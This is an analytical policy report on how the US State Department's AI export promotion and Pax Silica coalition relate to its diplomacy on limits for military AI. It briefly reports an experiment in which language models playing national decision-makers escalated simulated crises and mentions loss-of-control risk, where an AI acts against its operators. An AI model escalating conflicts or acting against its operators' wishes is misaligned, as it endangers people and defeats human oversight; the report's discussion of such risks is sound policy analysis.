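# The State Department's AI export promotion and its effect on AI arms control diplomacy

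## The State Department's two roles in AI

The United States Department of State has two roles in artificial intelligence. Starting in 2023, it led American efforts to get governments to agree on limits to how their armed forces use AI. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 gave it a second role, helping to persuade other countries to buy complete AI systems from American companies.

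Events in February 2026 illustrate both roles. Early that month, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss military AI. They considered a non-binding text of 20 points, with principles such as human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). About a third of the countries agreed to it, but the United States and China opted out, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Two weeks later, the State Department opened a "concierge" service for partner governments that want to buy American AI. About 270 diplomatic posts would help these governments and their companies acquire hardware and software, and the power and cooling systems to run them, according to Edwards (2026) in *State Department Launches AI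 Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners*.

The two events raise the question of whether the State Department can still negotiate limits on AI while promoting its export. The export promotion may also have contributed to the refusal in Spain, but the fact that both happened in the same month does not show that it did.

### Promotion, control and restraint

Export promotion is government help for domestic firms that sell abroad, such as advocacy, finance, introductions or faster licensing. The Commerce Department runs the largest American scheme for AI, the American AI Exports Program. Companies form a consortium and propose a full-stack package, which combines AI hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications in a single offer. The department presents the program as an addition to its older promotion tools, such as its Advocacy Center and its commercial officers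 abroad. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, a successful consortium stands to gain financing support, preferential export licensing and official help in securing deals, either through direct talks with a foreign government or through introductions to local partners.

An export control is a legal limit on what firms may sell or make available to foreign buyers, and advanced AI chips are a familiar example. The State Department takes part in the interagency review of every licence to export these chips, including licences for Nvidia's H200 processor, as a senior official confirmed in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Promotion through preferential licensing depends on export controls, because it benefits a company only where the law requires a licence.

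Restraint diplomacy seeks agreed limits on how states build or use a technology. Governments may write the limits into a treaty, make a political commitment without legal force, or settle for a measure that reduces risk, such as a hotline. The American example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in The Hague in 2023. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the governments that joined held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

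Export controls and restraint diplomacy both limit AI, but the United States can impose export controls alone, and they limit what foreigners get. In restraint diplomacy, it accepts a limit on its own conduct in return for other countries accepting the same limit. A government can therefore be strict about chip exports and have no interest in accepting limits itself.

Arms control, strictly speaking, is the part of restraint diplomacy that caps or bans particular weapons. Confidence-building measures are weaker, voluntary steps in which rivals share enough information to avoid an accidental war. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, because it has no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either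 country can build.

### Who holds the files

Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs since October 2025, is responsible for AI supply chains and sales. He previously worked at Google and advised the data company Palantir. Within weeks of taking office, he launched Pax Silica, the department's coalition on AI supply chains. In a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he divided the AI race into contests for innovation, market share and secure supply chains. In his account, winning market share means making American-led systems "the global default", with private companies doing the building while officials remove obstacles and reach agreements with other governments that make investment easier. He has also called the AI Exports Program "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI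 era pivot*. Three years earlier, that description would most obviously have fit the Political Declaration.

Thomas DiNanno, Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, is responsible for military AI. He also took office in October 2025, and his background is in arms control negotiation. According to ICDS's *Thomas G. DiNanno*, he led the 2020 talks with Russia on New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and a 2019 dialogue with China on space security. In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, and placed both the merged bureau and the new one under the office DiNanno now holds.

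That new bureau leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this work includes promoting American AI security as an international "gold standard" and imposing costs on adversaries who misuse AI systems. His account of the bureau did not mention agreed limits on military AI. Two years earlier, by contrast, the arms control bureau had a goal of promoting responsible behaviour with emerging military technologies, including AI, according to the introduction to *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an Arms Control Today interview with Mallory Stewart, the bureau's head at the time.

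DiNanno told the senators that he wants arms control agreements that are verifiable and enforceable. Without both qualities, and the political will to deal with violations, he said, a government is pursuing "the illusion of security". He also promised to reassess American participation in any agreement that constrains the United States or its interests. A voluntary declaration on military AI, with no inspectors or penalties, would do poorly by these standards even if the department were not promoting AI exports.

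The division between the two offices is less clear on international rules for AI in general, where Helberg often speaks for the administration. In June 2026 he said the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies that try to govern, but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). His examples were cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and he added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. In February 2026 he was in the American delegation to a summit in India, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, promoted the adoption of AI abroad and rejected global governance in the same remarks, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,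 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### Why some safety advocates look to arms control

Many people who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems think that a government or company that slows down for safety's sake will want to verify that its rivals are slowing down too. Arms control diplomats have worked on verification since the 1950s.

There are few published proposals for a working partnership with these diplomats, and even fewer name the State Department's bureaus as partners. The most direct is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a position paper by two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but that neither its diplomacy nor its technical methods are ready for AI. They conclude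 that AI researchers and "arms control diplomacy experts" must develop new methods together, with the researchers taking a leading role. One reason for researchers to lead is that the dangers are partly technical. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, in some runs suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict.

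Verification is the skill that advocates mention most. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned one Soviet missile and permitted another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable instrument can show, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, that an AI model will not do harm.

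Other researchers propose monitoring the hardware rather than examining the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, Baker similarly argued in 2023 that verifying an AI agreement might become no harder than verifying some nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods and institutions early.

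Diplomats are involved in verification because technical measurements cannot determine how much checking is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

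Daley's article also gives reason to doubt that verification will carry over easily to AI. To check that a training run (the long computation that produces a model) stayed under an agreed size, a monitor might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. This information would also show how fast the inspected country could mobilise its computers for national security. Fearing espionage, that country gives less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the monitoring country use the doubt to demand stricter inspection, which makes the fear of espionage worse. Better monitoring technology can speed up this cycle because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

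The State Department's experience with rivals is another reason to involve it in AI arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites as a precedent for technical work between the United States and China. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that the parties to decades of nuclear agreements with Moscow did not need to trust each other because the agreements allowed for distrust from the start.

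The State Department has some of this experience. War on the Rocks traces it from the 1963 hotline to a 1987 agreement that set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the department, with a counterpart in the Soviet defence ministry. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises. *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, describes both the centre and the office that dealt with AI in the same bureau before the reorganisation.

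Advocates of arms control ultimately want agreed limits, but they differ on whom those limits should cover. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with the armed forces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be fatal to humanity unless governments stop its development, also wants limits on civilian laboratories. MIRI believes its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would be technically sufficient today, but admits that the political will is missing. In a talk entitled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI said of governments in general that "we know how to do arms control", but cautioned that applying it to AI would not be easy. The State Department's diplomacy on military AI dealt only with how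 armed forces should use the technology, so MIRI would be using the diplomats' methods for a new purpose.

Critics doubt that arms control methods suit AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start with the power AI can give a state, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Another argument, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank concerned mainly with nuclear deterrence, is that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and talent. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that older treaties could measure, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

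Chips are the best reply to the counting objection, since a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power. The reply is only partial because, as Daley points out, developers keep getting more capability from the same hardware, and models can gain new abilities from extra computation after training. A cap on training would therefore gradually become less effective.

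R Street also thinks the Biden administration's talks with Beijing were greatly limited in what they could cover because China sent foreign ministry officials without technical training. This is a good reason to include engineers, as Fujimoto and Benz also want, but a weaker reason to exclude diplomats, because much of verification depends on what a government will tolerate.

### Three possible answers

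The hope of enlisting arms control diplomats depends on whether the State Department still has room for their work on AI. If it has lost that room, the remedy depends on the cause.

Crowding out is the claim that export promotion itself reduces restraint diplomacy, by drawing away staff and senior officials' attention or by weakening its message or credibility abroad. Common cause is the rival claim that a single presidential policy, for American dominance in AI and against international rules, both increased promotion and reduced restraint. On this view, the refusals would have happened even without export promotion. Coexistence is the view that one department can both sell AI and negotiate limits on it if its political leaders want both.

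## The 2025 tasking and the American AI Exports Program

The White House issued the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies, and the order turned one of them, the American AI Exports Program, into a presidential instruction. State's tasks in the two documents are to promote sales, argue for lighter AI rules and bring allies into line with American export controls, and none of these tasks concerns limits on military AI.

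### State's tasks in the AI Action Plan

The State Department's tasks are in the plan's third part, on international diplomacy and security. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the premise that the United States leads the world in data centres, computing hardware and models. The administration wants to turn this lead into a lasting alliance while keeping adversaries from profiting from American innovation and investment.

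Its first recommendation is an export program in which Commerce would collect proposals from groups of companies and choose among them. State would then help close the deals, along with three agencies that finance or prepare projects abroad: the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), an interagency body that the Secretary of State chairs, would also help. The administration wanted to offer American AI to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", and argued that countries that could not get American systems would turn to rivals.

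State and Commerce share the lead on international rules. In the administration's view, too many proposals from bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 have amounted to burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It therefore wants American diplomats to take part in these bodies and "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The administration also supports like-minded countries working together on AI. A diplomat could agree to a shared testing standard, for instance, but a binding limit would be much harder to reconcile with the instruction.

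The other tasks concern export controls. State and Commerce jointly lead work with other countries on protecting sensitive technology, including in basic research and universities. With help from Commerce, Defense and Energy, State also leads work on a "technology diplomacy strategic plan for an AI global alliance". The plan is meant to get key allies to adopt export controls that complement American ones, so that an adversary cannot buy from an ally what it cannot buy from the United States. The administration set no deadline for the plan and did not require State to publish it.

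The administration proposes putting pressure on allies that decline, using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with a third one. It also wants groups of willing countries to agree on controls without "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies", so its wariness of treaties applies even to restrictions aimed at its adversaries.

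The same part of the plan does warn that the most powerful models may pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate those risks with the developers. On biology, it says that cooperation with allies will be essential to getting other countries to screen orders for synthetic DNA as well, but it gives the specific tasks to federally funded research institutions, the White House science office and CAISI.

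According to the domestic part of the Action Plan, engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The plan's only response is a domestic research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, under the Defense Department's research agency. Fujimoto and Benz had a similar worry and called for arms control diplomats to help.

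The omission of restraint diplomacy is weaker evidence than an order to end it would be, because a plan for winning a technological race is unlikely to contain arms control instructions, and the department could have received them separately. Still, from July 2025 officials could cite a presidential priority when promoting AI exports, but the administration's main AI document gave them nothing comparable to cite for negotiating limits on military AI.

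### Executive Order 14320

The executive order gives State an advisory role in setting up the American AI Exports Program and choosing its export packages. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to establish the program, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the director of the White House science office. Commerce also chooses the packages, after consulting the same two officials and the secretaries of defence and energy.

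The State Department has a larger role after Commerce chooses the export packages. The order makes the Secretary of State responsible for developing and carrying out a single federal strategy to promote exports of American AI technologies and standards. He must coordinate technical, financial and diplomatic resources to support the chosen packages, as well as American participation in international initiatives and partnerships with individual countries for deploying AI. A smaller task is to work with the Small Business Administration on investment in American small businesses that develop AI or make the hardware for it.

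State must also help partner countries create "pro-innovation" conditions for American systems, in regulation, data and infrastructure, and analyse foreign regulations that could make American products less competitive. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a country's rules on data privacy or foreign investment may hold up a data centre project, and how American diplomats could try to remove the obstacle or negotiate protection against political risk.

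The department's efforts to sell American AI and to restrain AI could most easily conflict here. If a partner government proposed strict safety rules for civilian AI, State would have to examine them as a possible obstacle to sales, whatever their safety merits. The conflict is less direct for military AI, since a political commitment on human control of weapons does not stop an American company from selling cloud services to a foreign health ministry.

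The order also directs EDAG's members to use all the financial tools that the law allows. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantee loans from private banks. The International Development Finance Corporation can take an equity stake, share the financing or insure an investor against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies before anyone commits money to construction.

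### A commercial role older than the AI mandate

EDAG existed before President Trump's 2025 order on AI exports. The White House text traces it to a presidential memorandum of 21 June 2024, issued under Joe Biden, and to section 708 of the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019, a law from Trump's first term. The 2025 order gave the group a new priority and let the Small Business Administration and the White House science office appoint members to it.

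EDAG existed during the last seven months of the Biden administration, while State was still running the Political Declaration on military AI. This overlap weakens the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, that a department which helps companies sell has no room for arms control. But AI exports were not yet a presidential priority, so the larger and more prominent promotion effort since 2025 may have had effects that the older one did not.

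Caleb Orr, the Assistant Secretary of State for Economic, Energy and Business Affairs, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the State Department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 2025. *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*, a report on the hearing by the news agency IANS, also gives a Commerce Department figure of $428 billion in deals that its clients had confirmed during 2025. Both totals cover American business in general, so they do not measure AI sales. They cover different periods and may include some of the same deals.

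The hearing also raised doubts about whether the two departments had enough staff for this work and had divided it clearly enough. Commerce's Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the AI program overseas, has about 200 people and has offices at only about a third of American diplomatic posts. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, replied that those offices cover about 95 per cent of the world economy. Foreign governments served by the remaining posts, most of them in smaller markets, have to rely mainly on State's diplomats for help buying American AI.

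The export work falls on Commerce's trade officers, State's economic officials and the embassies, whereas the arms control bureau was responsible for the Political Declaration. This division by itself does not show that staff moved from one effort to the other. The two efforts more plausibly compete for the time of ambassadors and the Secretary of State, who are needed for both.

### How a package gets through the program

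The program began in October 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) asked the public how it should work. The questions covered what the packages should contain, how companies should form groups, foreign markets, federal support and national security regulations. On 16 March 2026, the department announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), that its call for proposals would open on 1 April and companies would have 90 days to apply, until 30 June.

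Commerce distinguished two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium can supply every layer of an AI system and keeps a standing offer for buyers worldwide. An on-demand consortium forms around one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that the deal needs. The spring call was for pre-set consortia.

Salesforce, an American business software company, put together one of the successful pre-set packages. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, using infrastructure in the United States, and manages data with Informatica. It includes Salesforce's own xGen models and models from third parties. Customers use these models through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

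A package of this kind must cover all five layers of the stack, from hardware to applications. The consortium needs no special legal form and can have any number of members, but one of them, the anchor member, must submit the proposal and take responsibility for it. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, explains that the anchor must be an American company with its headquarters and main place of business in the United States. A subsidiary of a foreign group does not qualify. The anchor should also have experience selling abroad and be able to deliver in several countries.

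Foreign companies can join as ordinary members unless they are Chinese or under Chinese control, a category that includes firms from Hong Kong and Macau. The program also bars Chinese technology from all the key layers of the package. A Dutch or Korean supplier could therefore take part, as long as an American company leads.

The rules on American content differ between hardware and models. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its total value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package below that threshold can still qualify, but its sponsors must show this in another way. For models, American persons or entities must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the intellectual property, or of the company that adapts an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) for the package.

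The proposal must then make a case for federal support. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, another legal guide, applicants must name at least one target country or regional bloc, identify their foreign competitors there and explain how the sale would serve American interests. The case is stronger where demand is clear and American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

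Commerce staff check that the proposal is complete, then review its substance. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether it is in the national interest, after consulting the secretaries of state, war (the administration's new title for the defence secretary) and energy and the head of the science office. He considers whether the proposal complies with the program's rules and how far it would advance the executive order's aims, as well as its national security implications and cybersecurity design.

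A successful package goes on what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls the "menu" that American officials offer to foreign buyers, and the consortium becomes eligible for the program's help with licences, finance and introductions. The Export-Import Bank launched its ExportAI initiative on 21 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But the Department of Commerce warned in its call for proposals that designation does not guarantee financing, a licence, successful advocacy or a contract.

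Priority in the licence queue may be the most valuable benefit. The earlier Mondaq guide notes reports of long licensing backlogs and many staff departures at Commerce, and priority helps a company more when the queue is long. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new chip rule in November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exporters of advanced chips generally need a licence. Companies that sell chips in those countries now have a stronger reason to seek designation.

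### What counts as security

The order requires every package to include measures for the security and cybersecurity of its AI models and systems. Applicants must also comply with American export controls, limits on investment abroad and policies on who may use the technology. According to Mondaq, Commerce examines each applicant's approach to export control, end use, cybersecurity and "other risk mitigation considerations" during selection.

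These conditions address the risk that a buyer will pass chips on to China, a hacker will steal a model, or a hostile government will get into a data centre through a component it supplied. The IANS report describes the program as an effort to spread American AI while preventing it from contributing to China's military modernisation.

People who work on AI safety also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, and about catastrophic misuse, such as a user designing a biological weapon with a model's help. The executive order mentions neither. Commerce officials could ask about both under the department's criteria on end use and "other risk mitigation considerations," but the wording leaves that to their discretion. Ordinary cybersecurity would help in some cases by keeping thieves from stealing a model and removing its safeguards,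 but it would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model or the model from behaving dangerously on its own.

Commerce could close part of this gap without new diplomacy. It runs both the exports program and CAISI, which the Action Plan put in charge of evaluating frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. It could require a CAISI evaluation before including a powerful model in the program. The order contains no such requirement, and the Action Plan says only that deals must meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards.

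Such a condition could help negotiators, because a government that tests what it sells can show its method and some results when it asks others to do the same. The condition would not be restraint diplomacy, since it would not require any other country to agree to anything.

### The first results

Fogel told the July hearing that Commerce had received 78 applications for pre-set consortia, about three times as many as it had expected. On 16 November 2026, almost sixteen months after the executive order, Commerce designated the first 33. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that the 33 consortia are led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

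By this time the program had become the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI. The program's menu includes business software like Salesforce's, so the term differs greatly from MIRI's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The November announcement listed approved sellers but did not award them export contracts. Commerce opened applications for on-demand consortia two weeks later, on 30 November. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report on the department's announcement by the Chinese technology site ITHome, says these consortia will get the same kinds of support as the pre-set ones. By early December, foreign buyers had had less than three weeks to choose from the list, so it is too soon to judge the program by its sales.

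Meanwhile, the administration continued to arrange very large sales directly with other governments. A week after the designations, it announced an agreement allowing Qatar to receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) puts the value at tens of billions of dollars. It describes the agreement as a follow-up to President Trump's May 2025 economic partnership with Qatar and does not mention the exports program.

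The Qatar agreement also has security conditions, which cover physical and remote access to the chips and require sellers to check who their customers are. Commerce's export control bureau will monitor compliance. Like the program's conditions, these conditions are mainly meant to keep the technology from unauthorized users.

The administration may also be preparing another label for the same companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from November, says officials planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The expected benefits are faster licences, government support abroad and access to federal finance. The exports program offers such similar benefits that it is hard to tell how much the two schemes differ.

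### Would the companies have sold anyway?

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft and keep it from becoming a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If it does become that, the program will use diplomatic effort without gaining much influence for the United States.

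The first list gives some support to this concern. Microsoft and IBM were selling worldwide long before the program existed, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The large number of applications does not resolve the concern, because companies would want faster licences and official introductions even if their deals did not depend on them.

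Under the program's rules, Commerce favours proposals where American involvement could change a buyer's decision. But a pre-set consortium applies before it has a particular buyer, so Commerce has to judge the applicant's description of a market. On-demand consortia should be easier to assess, since the department can ask whether a specific customer was about to choose a Chinese supplier.

Before the call for proposals, IAPS published an analysis that raised a related doubt about the program's effect where companies need no licence. It saw the order as an attempt to generalise the chip deals the administration made with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. Those deals were necessary because American law required a licence for the chips, and the government has less to offer when no licence is required.

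Government financing may not make up the difference. IAPS calculated at the time that the Export-Import Bank could lend about $100 billion more under its legal ceiling, and that the International Development Finance Corporation had only $11 billion available. Even if both had spent all of it on AI, the total funding available to American companies would not have grown much. IAPS did think partial financing could persuade exporters to change some of their plans, and noted that Congress could authorise more lending.

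### The case for selling a full stack

IAPS also questioned the requirement to sell a complete system. Companies rarely build infrastructure for a fixed list of applications, because customers keep finding new uses for AI, and the order did not make clear whether buyers could use the capacity for anything else. The requirement also fits poorly with the administration's wish that allies build on American technology, because a country that buys everything from the chips to the finished applications has little left to build.

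IAPS reports that Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, explained the administration's reasoning at an event. He said foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, struggle to sort through the American technology industry's many products, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also described this competition in its comments to Commerce, *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), which report that Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box". The companies say it combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and trained models for less technically advanced markets.

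Kratsios's argument is convincing for a small ministry with few engineers, but less so for a large European or Asian buyer that already has its own cloud provider and wants only chips or a model. The on-demand track addresses much of this problem by allowing partial packages.

That flexibility may weaken security. IAPS noted that a full stack is safer in high-risk countries, because hardware that runs only American models for agreed purposes is much less likely to be diverted or used in ways the United States opposes. An on-demand deal for chips alone would lose this protection unless Commerce replaced it with other conditions, such as the access rules and customer checks in the Qatar agreement.

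### Selling to countries that want to regulate

*America's AI Export Strategy*, a paper from New York University's Development Research Institute, raises a different objection that bears more directly on State. It credits the administration with creating the program but warns that dismissing other countries' wish to regulate could drive hesitant partners to Chinese suppliers. The institute recommends that the United States acknowledge other countries' right to regulate and tax technology, provided that they do not discriminate against American companies.

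The administration argues in the order and the Action Plan that burdensome rules hinder the spread of American AI. The two positions share the goal of selling more American systems but differ on what reassures a buyer. A government that worries about depending on a foreign supplier, or about the product's safety, may regard its own regulations as a condition for buying. A State Department official who campaigns against those regulations could make the sale harder.

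On this reasoning, export promotion does not have to weaken American interest in safety rules. A seller with a reputation for security could welcome common standards that its competitors would struggle to meet, and making American AI security an international "gold standard", as DiNanno wants, could serve that purpose. The July 2025 documents allow for American standards of this kind, but they give State much less room to accept standards written by another government or limits that would also apply to the United States.

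## Pax Silica, the State Department's AI supply-chain coalition

The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, but the State Department has its own AI coalition, Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"). Its member governments want to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres, and to rely less on China for it. Jacob Helberg said in June 2026 that the coalition met the need for a nimbler structure than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

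Pax Silica is a good test of whether the State Department's commercial work on AI could also help restrain the technology. Its members want American technology and investment, so Washington might be able to ask them to accept limits on AI in return.

### What the signatories agreed to

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) both list them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom.

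*Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates to the founders and gives an earlier date, 11 December. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of that month that both countries had taken part in the early discussions but had not signed. The earlier date probably comes from a separate statement on economic cooperation that Japan and the United States signed the day before the summit.

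The declaration is short and not legally binding. Its text appears with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The governments encourage partnerships across the AI supply chain, from mineral refining and energy to "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI models. They support a shared group of trusted AI developers and vendors. They also want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, protect private investment from dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology.

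The declaration's most relevant promise for exports is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full stack of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era chip export regulation that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. In March 2026 Carnegie noted that the new offer of access had no licensing requirements yet. The word "endeavor" leaves each government free to decide what to supply and when, and the declaration sets no deadlines, spending targets or complaints procedure.

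The Pax Silica declaration does not mention the military use of AI, safety testing or the dangers of AI systems. The closest it comes is a statement that "trustworthy systems are essential" to the signatories' security and prosperity. A government could read this as a reason to test how models behave, but elsewhere in the text trust is mostly about who supplies and controls a technology, as in the passages on reliable suppliers and trusted data networks. A country can therefore join without accepting any limits on military AI. The omission does not show that the signatories oppose such limits, since supply-chain agreements do not normally regulate weapons.

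NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a tougher version of the declaration as the complete text. In this version, the signatories stress the importance of coordinating enforcement to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and want to build "only" trusted networks. The Japanese copy has neither phrase, and refers to cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies".

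The governments more likely signed the Japanese wording. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same text, and ten members repeated its wording on enforcement when they cited the declaration in November 2026. The tougher version may have been a draft. If so, the founders accepted only a loose commitment even on keeping technology away from adversaries, the kind of limit Washington most wants from its partners.

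### From seven signatories to about 25

Qatar signed on to Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, and the United Arab Emirates did so two days later. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, said his country would get faster treatment from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. He also valued being confirmed as a trusted partner with access to technology that many countries lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026).

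India joined in February. According to an Asia Society analysis, India brought chip designers, mineral processing and the political weight of a member of the Quad, the group it forms with the United States, Japan and Australia. The Philippines joined in April with a plan for an industrial zone.

The largest group joined around the second summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June. The European Commission signed for the whole European Union, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Germany and Greece signed the same day. Helberg told the summit that the Netherlands had also joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week. That would bring the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The State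 Department then published a list of ten new signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Asia Society counts 24 members by the time of the summit, and ITIF counts 25 by August.

These totals exclude some countries that work with the coalition. Estonia became an observer in June and signed the separate Declaration on AI Opportunity, which had 35 signatories, according to the Estonian foreign ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the Pax Silica Declaration in a joint statement with the United States in January but is not a signatory. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* nevertheless calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and semiconductors. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore and the Philippines had signed by June.

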